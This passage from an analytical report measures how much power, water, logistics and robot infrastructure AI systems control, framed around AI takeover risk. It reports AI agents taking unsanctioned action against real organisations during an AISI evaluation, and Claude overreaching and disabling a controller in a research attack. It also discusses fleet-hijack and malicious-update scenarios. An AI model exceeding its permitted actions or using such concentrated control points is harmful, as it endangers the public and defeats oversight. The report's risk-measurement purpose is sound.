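By August, attackers seem to have been using AI against controllers more directly. OECD's *AI-Generated Exploits Used in Ongoing Attacks on U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2026) says US agencies had warned of attackers using AI-written programs against industrial controllers in energy, water and manufacturing. The entry, a machine-written summary, mentions a risk of disruption and equipment damage but describes no confirmed case. A person directing an AI-written program is also different from an AI agent choosing what to do.

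An AI system can do damage without gaining control. In September 2026, the security company Forescout reported that its researchers had used Claude to adapt an existing attack from one PLC to a similar one. The final stage took about eight and a half hours and cost $536. The researchers had to correct false leads and steer Claude out of dead ends. When they tried to extend the attack to keep control of the device, they permanently disabled it instead. Cybersecurity Dive attributes the mistake to Claude, which was trying to improve on an attack that already worked.

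Agents may not need so much help for long, because Forescout's researchers made much more progress with Claude Opus 4.6 than with the weaker model they tried first. The accident matters because industrial equipment can be sensitive to unexpected commands, so an agent that fails to take control of a plant may still stop it. If the controller needs replacing, the owner could face a long outage even though the attacker never gained control.

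Such an accident would set back an AI system seeking lasting power, because the system would lose the equipment and probably alert the owner. Clumsy agents are therefore more likely to cause disruption than a takeover, and their failures could be the early warning shots that Carlsmith expects.

In nearly all of this evidence, a person told the AI to attack something, whereas takeover scenarios usually involve AI systems acting against people's wishes. AI agents did act that way in July 2026, when they used the internet access AISI had given them for an evaluation to take unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs described in AISI's *Incident Report*. AISI paused its riskiest tests in response and has since added live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*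 (2026). Most internet-exposed plants have no comparable monitoring for agents that arrive from outside.

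## How much of power and water AI systems control

Control granted to AI systems leaves records, so it should be easier to measure than control they could obtain. Electricity companies publish figures, some of them in gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. But most of these figures measure the amount of equipment that software can control remotely, and don't show whether a learned model makes the decisions. Figures for water are much scarcer.

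For scale, China's total electricity demand reached a record 1,551 GW on 14 July 2026, according to Economic Information Daily's *迎峰度夏迎来“AI调度员”* (2026). ERCOT, which runs the grid for most of Texas, manages about 1,250 generating units with a combined capacity of 142.6 GW.

### Forecasts in the control room

Grid operators must match supply to demand from moment to moment, so they forecast constantly. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes two forecasting tools that use machine learning. One predicts how much charge Texas's large batteries will hold, and the other predicts demand from big customers that can vary their consumption. Both update hourly and forecast up to a week ahead. The tools only give advice, which staff read on an internal website before deciding what to do.

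ERCOT was also developing a machine-learning tool to find errors in the data behind its electricity prices. Its existing checks followed fixed rules, and some errors could go unnoticed for more than six months.

The use of AI in outage planning was less advanced. ERCOT lists predicting unplanned generator failures as a possible use of machine learning, and suggests that language models could one day estimate repair times and help set priorities after a storm. It says adoption has been slow, partly because engineers hesitate to trust results they can't explain. It also mentions messy data, too few trained staff, and security standards that limit its use of cloud computing.

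Software already dispatches generators in Texas. Every few minutes, it works out the cheapest safe combination of power stations and sends each one an output target. The software solves equations that engineers wrote, and in August 2025 ERCOT listed machine learning only as a possible way to speed up related calculations. A survey that counted all automated dispatch as AI could therefore attribute control of up to 142.6 GW in Texas to AI systems, while one that counted only learned models making dispatch decisions would find none on ERCOT's list.

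### Chinese dispatchers and their AI assistants

Chinese grid companies have gone further and brought AI into the dispatch room. On a hot day in August 2026, dispatchers in Hangzhou had to relieve an overloaded substation. The shift leader typed the problem into a system called Guangqing, which produced a map of the load and a plan for rerouting power. He told Zhang, Zhang and Zhang (*电网调度效率提升三倍*, 2026) that dispatchers base their instructions on such plans, which saves at least half an hour compared with planning by hand.

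The system holds a map of Hangzhou's 505 substations and 9,517 power lines. It advises on a large grid, where demand reached 24.85 GW that summer, about 1.6 percent of China's record demand. But people still issue the instructions, and the city's grid company hasn't published how often they follow the system's advice. Dispatchers in nearby Jiaxing use a similar assistant, which helped the person on duty deal with a fault hours after a typhoon, according to China Daily (2025).

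State Grid, the state-owned company that runs most of China's power grid, has its own AI model, Guangming, which takes seconds to calculate several ways of shifting load and recommend one. Dispatchers adopt more than 90 percent of its recommendations, according to a company official quoted in Science and Technology Daily's *“AI+电力”初步形成协同联动新格局* (2026).

This approval rate is the best figure available for AI that needs a person's approval, but on its own it doesn't show whether dispatchers catch the bad plans. It also doesn't show how many plans there were, and ninety percent of ten thousand plans a day would matter much more than ninety percent of ten. Some plans also move far more electricity than others.

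Xiong'an, a new city south of Beijing, has the clearest approval rule. Every instruction from its dispatch agent has to pass a safety check and get a person's confirmation, and the system logs each step, a dispatcher told Li (2026), in *雄安有个“电力智能管家”*. The agent has been on trial since February 2026 and predicts conditions on the local grid 48 hours ahead. When several lines fail, it can give the dispatcher a ranked set of plans within a minute, while the old method could take hours. By late July it had dealt with just over 20 abnormal events. That number is small, but it is a better measure of the agent's use than the size of the network would be.

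Economic Information Daily reports that people in the industry expect AI to keep assisting, and humans to keep making the decisions, for a considerable time. The climate scientist Deliang Chen told the newspaper that a dispatch system must also explain its reasons and the risks, because public safety depends on it.

*新研究提出大模型智能体电网调度框架* (Zhu, 2026) describes a proposal from a team led by South China University of Technology to bring language-model agents into power grid control rooms in three stages. The agents would first help with demanding tasks such as forecasting and accident analysis, then work across several control desks, and finally carry out dispatch from start to finish under human supervision. Nobody has deployed the last stage, but a count could track how many control rooms have reached each stage.

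### Where the loop starts to close

Shenzhen has come closest to automatic control among these Chinese cities. Its grid company has used a large model called Lingxi for more than a year. It checks an operation ticket, the written sequence of switching steps for a job, in under 20 seconds, a check that used to take a dispatcher about half an hour. This year the company added Lingxi to the process that restores power automatically after a fault on the local 10-kilovolt network. Successful restorations now take 1.5 minutes on average, according to Science and Technology Daily's *国内首个超大城市电网调度大模型“天璇-灵曦”在深圳运行满周年* (2026).

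A restoration that fast leaves little time for anyone to review it, but it is unclear how much Lingxi contributes. Grids have long had conventional programs that isolate a broken line and reconnect customers by another route, and Lingxi may only advise such a program on its strategy. The 1.5-minute restoration is therefore evidence of fast automation that involves AI, but not that the AI operates the switches.

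Lingxi also forecasts overloads. When it predicts one, the city's virtual power plant centre immediately asks other companies for a set amount of help, and those companies adjust car chargers, air conditioning and batteries. A forecast can therefore lead to physical changes at hundreds of sites, even though it is formally only advice, so an inventory should include what happens after each forecast.

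Lingxi also influences which alarms dispatchers see, which a count of switches would miss. Shenzhen's local network produces 20,000 to 30,000 alarm signals a day, and Lingxi filters them before they reach the dispatchers. One dispatcher's daily load fell from about 750 signals to fewer than 50. This probably helps him notice real faults, since 750 alarms are too many to study carefully. But he now depends on Lingxi to show him when something is wrong, including when Lingxi itself has made a mistake.

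### Power stations

China's largest relevant example in power generation is a 10 GW complex of hydropower, wind and solar plants on the Yalong River in Sichuan. In July 2026 its owner launched an AI platform for forecasting, dispatch, monitoring and electricity trading, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). One official said the platform had cut the time needed to forecast river flow and plan operations from one or two hours to about 10 minutes. The complex's capacity could reach 78 GW by 2035.

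The 10 GW figure is the capacity of the plants the platform covers, and on this evidence it should not be entered as capacity under AI control. The platform's designers say it chooses the mix of generating units and plans how to absorb wind and solar power, but a person could still approve every schedule. The owner would have to supply the amount of capacity the AI can change by itself.

A learned controller inside a single power station would have a narrower job, such as adjusting the fuel and air in a boiler every few minutes. AI appears to be moving into this kind of work. In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI*, Lee (2026), who runs the security company Dragos, writes that early adopters are putting AI applications and controllers into operation and that some are exploring AI agents at battery, solar and wind farms. He doesn't say how many plants or megawatts are involved,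 so these should be counted.

US government documents don't show how much power and water infrastructure AI systems control. Crichton and colleagues found that the AI inventories published by federal agencies covered only the agencies' own uses, so a power company's boiler controller would not appear. The Department of Homeland Security had sorted more than 150 uses of AI in critical infrastructure into ten categories, but did not specify the individual uses. A grid operator could get better data with a short questionnaire. ERCOT already deals with all 1,250 units in its area, and could ask each owner whether a learned model changes any setting without approval, and within what limits.

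### Batteries, car chargers and heat pumps

A virtual power plant is software that coordinates many small devices so that together they do the work of a power station. If 500,000 households each have a device that can raise or lower its demand by 4 kW, the operator can change total demand by 2 GW.

The British energy software company Kraken's virtual power plant had reached about 2 GW by July 2025, when Transport and Energy's *Kraken hits 2GW for virtual power plant* (2025) reported more than 500,000 connected devices, including electric cars, heat pumps, home batteries, solar panels and thermostats. In December the company reported a total of 5.7 GW in *No coal for Christmas!* (2025) and compared it to Europe's largest coal-fired power station.

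The capacity of the household devices Kraken manages grew from 2 GW in July to 2.5 GW in December, or about 25 percent. The headline figure nearly tripled over those five months, mainly because the December figure included 3.2 GW of power generation and large batteries, which the July figure left out. Kraken already had that business in July, when it handled around half of the UK's grid-scale batteries.

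Kraken's devices clearly belong under closed-loop control, since nobody approves each charging session. It is less certain that they belong under AI control. Kraken's *Building the largest EV VPP in the world* (2025) calls the company's scheduling "optimisation", which could equally mean a learned model that chooses when each car charges or a conventional program that finds the cheapest hours by fixed rules and uses machine learning only to predict prices or when drivers will unplug. BusinessGreen's *E.ON teams up with Kraken to launch AI-led smart energy management service* says a related service uses AI and machine learning to shift consumption automatically, but this launch description doesn't establish who or what makes the final choice.

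A learned model that sets the charging schedules could produce unexpected schedules for every car at once. If the model only predicts when drivers will unplug, a bad prediction may leave some cars half charged, but the fixed rules still limit what happens to the rest.

China's virtual power plants are larger in total. They could adjust up to 20.428 GW at the end of June 2026, according to a National Energy Administration figure reported by Xinhua. This is about 1.3 percent of record national demand. At a charging station in Chengdu, drivers can sell electricity back to the grid, and an official there said AI would schedule the charging and discharging of connected cars within limits that each driver sets for range and battery level.

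Most of the 20 GW probably doesn't work this way yet. Gao Hongchao, who works on a national research project on virtual power plants, says in Dialogue Earth's *How far can AI improve China's power grid?* that their use of AI is at a very early stage and mostly supports human decisions. He gives reliability as the reason. The 20 GW is therefore best treated as the amount that AI systems could control if operators changed the software. The amount they control now is unknown and probably small.

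The capacity a virtual power plant can adjust also differs from how much it is used. One company in southern China told Economic Information Daily (*电力如何被调度？*, 2026) that the customers it coordinates had responded to grid requests 18 times in 2026. A virtual power plant might have gigawatts available but command them for only a few dozen hours a year. Those hours matter for everyday influence over the grid, but the full capacity matters more for takeover risk, because an AI system that misused its authority would not have to wait for a request.

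### Remote control by inverter manufacturers

Solar panels also add up, and one company can often reach a great many of them. Each installation needs an inverter, which converts the panels' direct current into the alternating current the grid uses and can also change or stop the site's output. Almost 3,000 GW of solar capacity worldwide depends on inverters, and modern ones are usually online and remotely controllable, according to IEA's *Inverter supply chains and cybersecurity* (2026). Manufacturers use the connection to monitor equipment and send software updates.

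The best-known estimate of how much solar capacity manufacturers can control remotely is in SolarPower Europe's *Solutions for PV Cyber Risks to Grid Stability* (2025), which the engineering consultancy DNV wrote for the European solar industry association. DNV estimated that 13 manufacturers could each remotely control more than 5 GW in Europe in 2023, and seven of them more than 10 GW. Its simulations suggested that a targeted compromise of 3 GW could significantly affect the European grid.

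Data on how much equipment each manufacturer had installed was not readily available, so DNV used shipments to Europe from 2015 to 2023, which totaled about 350 GW. It assumed that every manufacturer could remotely access 70 percent of its devices. The real share surely varies, because some owners never connect their inverters and some manufacturers hand control to others. DNV also assumed that any remote access is enough to start, stop and reconfigure a device. It describes this assumption as true of most sites or as a worst case.

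The published totals of seven manufacturers above 10 GW and 13 above 5 GW look slightly too high, even on these assumptions. Taking 70 percent of each manufacturer's shipments in DNV's chart gives six and 12. The chart yields the published totals only if its "all others" group is counted as a single manufacturer. This barely affects the conclusion. Even if manufacturers could reach only 35 percent of their devices, six would still have more than 5 GW each.

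Commercial interests may have shaped the study's recommendations more than its estimates. The study recommends limits on remote control from outside the EU, and SolarPower Europe says the European Inverter Forum contributed technical input. European inverter makers would benefit if such limits held back their Chinese competitors. As for the estimates, a solar association has little to gain from exaggerating the dangers of solar power, and anyone can repeat the arithmetic with a different assumption.

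The estimate describes what a manufacturer's staff and software could do. DNV didn't examine whether any AI system makes these decisions, so the estimate doesn't count as AI control. It belongs in a separate column because it shows how quickly the AI column could grow. If a company with access to 10 GW of inverters put an AI agent in charge of its management platform, the agent would gain authority over all 10 GW without anyone visiting the installations. An agent that broke into the platform could gain the same reach.

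Governments have begun to limit this remote access. Lithuania began restricting remote control of inverters in May 2025 and extended the rules to existing installations a year later. The EU has announced it will stop funding projects that use inverters from countries it considers high-risk. The IEA expects the EU rule to cover only large EU-funded projects. That would leave out most rooftops, and rooftops held 65 percent of Europe's solar capacity in 2024. A yearly estimate of manufacturers' remote access would show whether such rules work, if it counted actual connections instead of relying on the 70 percent assumption.

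The grid operator may have much less control over these devices than their manufacturers do. Southern China had about 87 GW of small-scale solar in five provinces in September 2026. A manager at a subsidiary of the regional grid company complained to Economic Information Daily that the company often couldn't see what the panels were doing, forecast their output reliably or get commands through to them. The grid company is building a platform to fix this. As it succeeds, a central program will be able to control more of the 87 GW, and the region's grid will probably run more safely. The platform would also make it easier to give an AI system that control later.

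### Pumps, chemicals and air

AI could take over three main jobs at water companies. The first is running pumps, such as those that fill hilltop tanks. The second is adding treatment chemicals such as chlorine, where the right dose changes with the flow and quality of the water. The third is blowing air into wastewater tanks so that bacteria can break down the sewage. A learned controller might predict how much air the bacteria will need and turn down the blowers when it can.

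Conventional automation already does all three without machine learning. For example, a dosing pump can follow a flow meter, and blowers can follow an oxygen sensor. A utility that reports "smart" aeration in a survey may be using a controller from the 1990s. A useful survey would have to establish whether a machine-learning model sets the dose or the blower speed, and whether an operator approves each change.

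Crichton and colleagues reviewed AI in US infrastructure in 2024. Their sources contained no examples of current or near-term AI use in water companies' control systems, or even in the companies' office computing, but did include ideas for the longer term.

This is weak evidence that AI was absent. The documents they had from the Environmental Protection Agency, which oversees the sector, were old and short on detail, so they turned to academic reviews of water research. Many of the uses in those reviews existed only in theory or in a laboratory. One was an irrigation system trained on real data but never tried in a field. Neither kind of source would have included a utility that bought a learned pump controller without publicizing it. The finding is also more than two years old, which is a long time in AI. The US figure for AI control of pumping, dosing and aeration is therefore best entered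 as unknown, because entering zero would make the results of the first proper survey look like a sudden wave of adoption.

Such a survey is difficult because the US has more than 150,000 water systems, many of which belong to small towns. Crichton and colleagues stress that infrastructure providers differ greatly in money, data and technical staff, so results from large city utilities are a poor guide to small ones. A small utility may also leave its control system to a contractor and not know whether the software contains a learned model.

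A random sample would solve part of the problem. Suppose a regulator surveyed 1,500 systems and found that 30 of them, or 2 percent, had AI that adjusted equipment without human approval. The number of such systems nationwide would then probably be between about 1,900 and 4,100. That estimate is precise enough to detect a tenfold increase, but not a 25 percent increase. The sample would also have to include utilities that ignore questionnaires, since those that reply may be the ones with spare staff.

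Counting the water systems that AI controls would still be a poor measure of how many people depend on AI. Clayton County's water authority in Georgia serves as many people as 176 towns the size of Braham, Minnesota, but if it adopted AI control, the count would rise by only one. A survey should therefore also record how many people each system serves and the volume of water it handles.

Regulators could also ask the companies that sell control software how many sites their learned models control. There are far fewer vendors than utilities, and their answers would show how many utilities depend on the same model. Vendors have a reason to exaggerate in their advertising, so regulators would need to check a sample of the sites.

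### The latest figures

| Sector | Measure | Latest value | Date | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power: Texas grid | Capacity dispatched by learned models | None listed | August 2025 | Over a year old; covers only the grid operator's own uses |
| Power: Hangzhou grid | Network covered by AI advice | 505 substations | August 2026 | Shows coverage rather than use |
| Power: State Grid, China | AI plans that dispatchers adopt | Over 90 percent | August 2026 | Company figure; number and size of plans unknown |
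| Power: Shenzhen grid | Average time for automatic restoration | 1.5 minutes | September 2026 | AI's share of the decision unclear; no capacity given |
| Power: Yalong River plants | Capacity covered by an AI platform | 10 GW | July 2026 | AI's authority to act alone unclear |
| Power: learned control inside power stations | Capacity or number of plants | Unknown | – | US federal inventories cover only agencies' own AI |
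| Power: Kraken, household devices | Capacity under automatic control | 2.5 GW | December 2025 | Company figure; role of machine learning unclear |
| Power: Kraken, generation and large batteries | Controllable capacity | 3.2 GW | December 2025 | Company figure; role of machine learning unclear |
| Power: virtual power plants in China | Maximum adjustable capacity | 20.428 GW | June 2026 | AI mostly advises |
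| Power: solar inverters in Europe | Manufacturers with remote control of over 5 GW each | 13 | 2023 | Assumes access to 70 percent of devices; measures vendor control, not AI control |
| Water: pumping, US | Systems or volume under AI control | Unknown | 2024 review | Old sources with little detail |
| Water: treatment dosing, US | Systems or volume under AI control | Unknown | 2024 review | Small utilities may not know what their software contains |
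| Water: wastewater aeration, US | Systems or volume under AI control | Unknown | 2024 review | Easy to confuse with conventional automation |

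## How much of logistics and manufacturing AI systems control

The robot industry counts its machines far more thoroughly than water companies count theirs. Factories worldwide had about 5 million industrial robots in 2025, but most of them repeat movements that an engineer programmed in advance. The largest driverless taxi company in the United States has about 4,000 cars, and a trained AI system drives every one, so this much smaller fleet is better evidence of AI control.

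### Driverless taxis and lorries

Waymo (2026), the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, said it had 3,000 vehicles in February. By October it had 4,000 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026). *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) also mentions a target of 8,000 by the end of 2026, which would mean doubling the fleet in about ten weeks. A count should exclude these planned vehicles. The world total is higher than Waymo's fleet because Baidu and other Chinese companies also run driverless taxis.

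Waymo served 13 metropolitan areas by September but doesn't publish exact fleet sizes for them, according to *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026). California's regulator publishes much more about the cars' activity. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that they drove 33.3 million miles in the state in the third quarter of 2026, nearly double the total a year earlier, and completed 4.08 million rides, up 53 percent.

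Over the summer, miles rose 18 percent and rides fell 3 percent compared with the second quarter, because cars drove nearly half of their miles with no rider aboard. Miles are the better measure of control, because software also drives the empty cars. For takeover risk, the size of the fleet probably matters more than either measure, since software could also send out the parked cars.

Driverless lorries are harder to count. California's figures come from the regulator of passenger services, so they leave out freight. Companies report their lorry fleets separately, if they report them at all.

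### Who controls a driverless fleet

The software in a Waymo car steers and brakes that car. A separate system decides which car picks up which passenger, and the company can change how all the cars behave at once. For example, it kept them off freeways for more than two months in 2026, until the end of July. Recalls can also cover nearly the whole fleet. *After 3,900 Waymo Recalls, The US Suggests Removing Brake Requirements For Robotaxis* (Hawkins, 2026) puts the number of recalls close to the total number of cars Waymo had at the time. An inventory should therefore list Waymo's 4,000 cars as one fleet under one operator.

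People still help the cars through difficult situations. In February, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time, or one for every 43 vehicles. Some of them work in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The assistants respond to requests from the cars, but the driving software decides how to use their answers, whereas in an advisory system a person makes the decision.

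Waymo told Congress that its staff had never driven the cars remotely. According to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), some US staff can prompt a stopped car to move out of a traffic lane at 2 miles per hour, but they had done so only in training. Senator Markey's office, which questioned Waymo, the driverless lorry company Aurora and five others, says remote operators' work is important and little understood.

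Using California's data, Hubbard counts 161,824 remote-assistance stops in the third quarter, or about one every 206 miles. The rate was the same in the second quarter, so the cars had not become less dependent on people. This rate deserves as much attention as the size of the fleet, because a steep fall would mean that the AI could manage with far fewer humans.

Seventy remote assistants couldn't take over if thousands of cars needed help at once. In December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights in part of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped in the road. Waymo said afterwards that its cars had sent so many requests for confirmation at dark junctions that some waited too long for a reply. The power cut disrupted the car service even though nobody had attacked either system.

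A worker who reaches a stranded driverless taxi can usually drive it away, but this may not remain possible. In July 2026, US regulators took the first steps toward allowing driverless taxis without steering wheels, and eventually without brake pedals, according to ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026). Depot staff would still have some control, because the cars need people to charge, clean and repair them. If the staff stopped work, most of the fleet would probably be off the road within a day or two.

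### Warehouses, ports and mines

Companies sold 117,500 transport and logistics robots for professional use in 2025, up 21 percent, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). These robots mostly carry goods around warehouses, factories and other sites. The federation collected the data from 238 suppliers, didn't scale them up to the whole industry, and strongly discourages comparisons between its yearly reports because the sample changes. The figure also measures sales rather than the number of robots in use.

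Amazon, which has the best-known fleet, said in mid-2025 that it had deployed its millionth robot and introduced DeepFleet, an AI model that coordinates the robots' movements. Amazon expected it to cut their travel time by 10 percent. Each robot's own controls run its wheels and stop it if something is in the way, while fleet software decides which robot goes where and by what route. Poor assignments or routes could jam a warehouse even if every robot was working perfectly.

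One million is an upper bound on the number of Amazon robots that AI directs. The total includes robotic arms and other machines that don't need routes, and Amazon didn't say how many robots were following DeepFleet's decisions. Amazon's researchers have described models that learn to predict how robots will move through a building, but conventional routing software could use those predictions and still set the routes. Amazon could narrow the estimate by reporting how many robots take routes directly from the model and how often staff or other software override them. The fleet also still depends every day on warehouse workers, who repair robots and clear fallen goods from the floor.

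Ports and mines had driverless machines long before modern AI. A container terminal in Rotterdam began using driverless vehicles in 1993, and the mining company Rio Tinto started testing driverless haul trucks in Australia in 2008. These machines can follow mapped routes while conventional software keeps them apart, which is much easier in a fenced-off mine than on a public street. A count of driverless haul trucks or automated cranes would therefore mix old automation with new AI. Separating the two would require owners to report whether a learned model chooses the route, drives the vehicle or only detects obstacles.

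Whether an AI system controls a whole fleet or a single vehicle is especially important at mines. A system that dispatched every haul truck could stop the whole mine, even if ordinary software did all the driving. That would be more disruptive than the crash a system could cause by driving one truck.

### Five million industrial robots

The number of industrial robots in use rose 9 percent in 2025 to 5 million, more than double the number seven years earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. Factories installed more than 600,000 new robots, up 11 percent. The federation expects 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029.

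China accounts for nearly all of the recent growth in robot installations. It installed 354,000 robots in 2025, which was 20 percent more than in 2024 and 59 percent of the world total. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports that installations in Chinese car factories rose 38 percent. The rest of the world installed about 247,000 robots in both 2024 and 2025. A takeover indicator based on the world total would mostly have tracked investment by Chinese factories.

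None of these totals measures AI control. International Federation of Robotics (2026) defines an industrial robot as an automatically controlled, reprogrammable machine that can move in at least three axes. A robot can meet that definition without any AI. To program a welding robot, for example, an engineer can move its arm to each point on a seam, save the positions and set the speed between them. The robot then repeats the sequence on every car body. If a body arrives five centimetres out of place, the robot will weld in the wrong spot unless a sensor catches the error.

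AI can take over some or all of this work. A learned model might use a camera image of jumbled parts to select which one to pick up, while an ordinary program moves the arm. A more capable model might control the entire movement and adjust it when a part slips. Both robots could appear in a survey as "AI-powered", although an error by the first model would usually only make the arm pick up the wrong part.

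The federation says robots that use AI to work independently are becoming more common, but its totals don't count them separately. If AI directed every robot installed in 2025 and no others, it would direct only about 12 percent of the 5 million in use. The actual share could be higher, because a factory can add a camera and a learned model to an old robot arm. Such upgrades also mean the AI share could grow much faster than the number of robots.

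Robot density helps show how hard it would be to do without robots. South Korea has 1,066 industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, or about one for every nine workers, while the world average is 152. If the robots stopped, Korean manufacturers would presumably have more trouble finding enough people to do the work by hand than manufacturers in countries with fewer robots, whether or not the robots contained any AI.

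### Machine learning in process plants and factories

Refineries and chemical plants run continuous processes, so the relevant unit to count is the control loop, such as a temperature reading and the valve that responds to it. A large refinery can have thousands of loops, but a company that announces "AI control" of a plant may mean that AI controls only two of them.

At Yokkaichi, Yokogawa's learned controller has set two valves for more than four years, and operators can switch it off. The learned controllers at the Fadhili gas plant run a larger part of the process, but still only one part. These deployments show that machine learning can directly control equipment in a working plant, but not how common this is, since vendors announce their successes and plants have little reason to announce anything. A useful survey would ask each plant how many control loops a learned model runs, how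 long it has done so, and how often operators have switched it off.

Procter & Gamble's AI models are the strongest example so far of AI control in factories, because they use feedback to adjust real production automatically. But each model is built for a specific task, so even a rollout to every factory wouldn't put a general AI model in control of the machines.

There is much less evidence that general AI models command machines in everyday production. The agents that Köhle and colleagues tested ran only a simulated factory. They used Gemma4:31B, a model anyone can download, so a manufacturer could try something similar without access to a leading company's best system. The simulated machines also accept commands in the same form as many real ones, and Köhle and colleagues say real equipment could replace them directly.

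Köhle and colleagues cite two other teams that went beyond simulation. One used a language model to operate real machines, and the other put agents in charge of machines on a physical shop floor, where the agents negotiated over which machine should do each job. A count of production use should include only factories that depend on such agents to fill orders. These trials don't show that any factory does, so the number is best recorded as unknown.

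### Humanoid robots

Humanoid robots are more likely to run general AI models because their makers want them to do many kinds of work. Their numbers are rising quickly, but estimates of shipments vary widely. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives worldwide estimates of 19,100 from one research company and more than 22,000 from another, Counterpoint. It also reports a Chinese industry alliance's figure of more than 30,000 for Chinese makers alone. Tao and Zhang (2026), in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, cite a still higher figure from a different Chinese industry group. Switching sources between reports could make the number of humanoids appear to double.

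Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 humanoid robot shipments in the third quarter, bringing its total for 2026 to over 38,000, according to Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). In the first half of the year, it counted nearly four times as many shipments as in the same period a year earlier.

Many humanoid robots don't do industrial work. Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026) reports that most of the recent growth came from robots serving the public in places such as parks and shops. The International Federation of Robotics counted only about 7,000 sales in 2025 because it excluded robots for research and entertainment and those 140 centimetres or shorter. It adds that most current uses are specialised and often need a person to operate the robot remotely. Robots operated this way shouldn't count as AI-controlled.

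The humanoid robot market is highly concentrated. Chinese makers supplied more than 97 percent of humanoids in the first half of 2026, according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026). AgiBot alone shipped 9,700, or 43.1 percent of Counterpoint's total, and had built 20,000 altogether by September, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). If AgiBot can update all its robots remotely, it may have remote access to more general-purpose robots than any other organisation.

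### RAND's software update argument

A warning by Vermeer and colleagues at RAND centers on remote updates. They argue that people will buy large numbers of robots for ordinary work, and that many of these robots will share software and therefore weaknesses. An attacker, which could be a state, a criminal group or a misaligned AI system, could exploit one of these weaknesses to redirect many robots at once. With a sufficiently general AI, the robots could work out how to carry out an instruction, so the attacker wouldn't need to steer each one.

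Vermeer and colleagues think the worst cases require robots that combine mobility, skilled hands and enough onboard computing power to run a very capable AI model. They consider specialised machines much safer because a hijacked robot vacuum cleaner, for example, can do little harm.

The robots that exist in the millions lack at least one of these features. Industrial arms can be strong and precise, but most are bolted to the floor. Companies sold almost 34.2 million consumer robots in 2025, mostly for household tasks, and these can move around but can't lift much. Driverless cars are fast and heavy but have no hands. Humanoids come closest to having all of the features, and there are tens of thousands of them. RAND's estimate of how many bodies AI agents might have is much larger because it counts mobile robots, driverless vehicles and drones.

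The argument is therefore mainly about the future, perhaps the near future. If humanoid shipments kept quadrupling every year, makers would have sold more than a million by the end of 2028. But sales of few products grow that fast for long, and the federation lists high costs and the lack of a strong business case as obstacles.

Vermeer and colleagues suggest limiting a robot's speed, range of motion and torque (the turning force of a joint) to suit each job. A malicious update could remove a limit that exists only in software, but it can't give the robot a stronger motor or a larger battery, so a weak motor enforces such a limit more reliably. Robots that care for elderly people are a difficult case because they need enough strength to lift a person.

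Battery life limits how long hijacked robots could act. A humanoid typically works for a few hours before it has to recharge, and people could switch off the power to its charger. That would help much more against robots trying to hold a building for a month than against a sudden attack, since robots could cause a lot of disruption in an hour.

Robots' poor dexterity offers less lasting protection. Today's humanoids struggle to handle objects reliably, partly because of their AI models, which an update could improve. Robots that shops bought to greet customers might then be able to use tools, within the limits of their fingers and sensors. A count of robots should therefore record both what they do now and what their hardware could do with better software.

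To make updates safer, RAND proposes allowing them only while a robot is at rest and connected by cable to an authorised charging station. This would make it harder for an outsider to hijack a robot while it is working, but would do little against a malicious update from the manufacturer or from someone who had broken into its systems. Because humanoids have to charge so often, most might receive the malicious update within a day. Updating a few hundred robots first and waiting a week would give people a chance to notice a problem, which thousands of organisations didn't have when CrowdStrike's faulty update crashed their computers.

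Robots also break down. As long as people make and fit the spare parts, a hijacked fleet would shrink as joints wear out and batteries fail. Whether robots could eventually do all this work themselves matters more to a lasting takeover than to a short attack.

These limits make RAND's scenario more convincing as a warning about disruption than about takeover. Vermeer and colleagues also concede that bans would be hard to enforce and that most restrictions would have economic costs. But they are right that changing designs is cheaper while the industry is young. A rule limiting each robot to the strength, movement and computing power its job requires would be easier to apply to 50,000 humanoids than to 5 million.

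### The latest figures

| Sector | Measure | Latest value | Date | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis: Waymo | Vehicles | 4,000 | October 2026 | One operator |
| Driverless taxis: Waymo in California | Miles driven in a quarter | 33.3 million | Third quarter of 2026 | One state; nearly half the miles without riders |
| Driverless taxis: Waymo in California | Remote-assistance stops | 4.9 per 1,000 miles | Third quarter of 2026 | Treats easy and difficult problems alike |
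| Driverless lorries | Vehicles | No combined figure | – | Companies report separately, if at all |
| Mining: driverless vehicles | Vehicles that learned models direct | Unknown | – | Easy to confuse with conventional automation |
| Ports: automated cranes and vehicles | Machines that learned models direct | Unknown | – | Easy to confuse with conventional automation |
| Logistics robots for professional use | Units sold in a year | 117,500 | 2025 | Sample of suppliers; AI share unknown |
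| Warehouses: Amazon | Robots deployed | 1 million | Mid-2025 | Upper bound; number following DeepFleet unknown |
| Industrial robots | Units in use | 5 million | 2025 | Most repeat fixed programs; AI share unknown |
| Industrial robots | Units installed in a year | Over 600,000 | 2025 | Mostly reflects investment in China |
| Refining and chemicals | Control loops under learned control | Unknown; a few published cases | 2026 | Vendors publicise successes |
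| Factories: general AI models | Sites where they command machines in daily production | Unknown | – | Trials are easy to mistake for production |
| Humanoid robots | Units shipped | Over 38,000 | January to September 2026 | Estimates differ by a factor of two; people operate some remotely |
| Humanoid robots: AgiBot | Share of world shipments | 43.1 percent | First half of 2026 | Company citing one research firm's count |

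## How much control would be enough to matter

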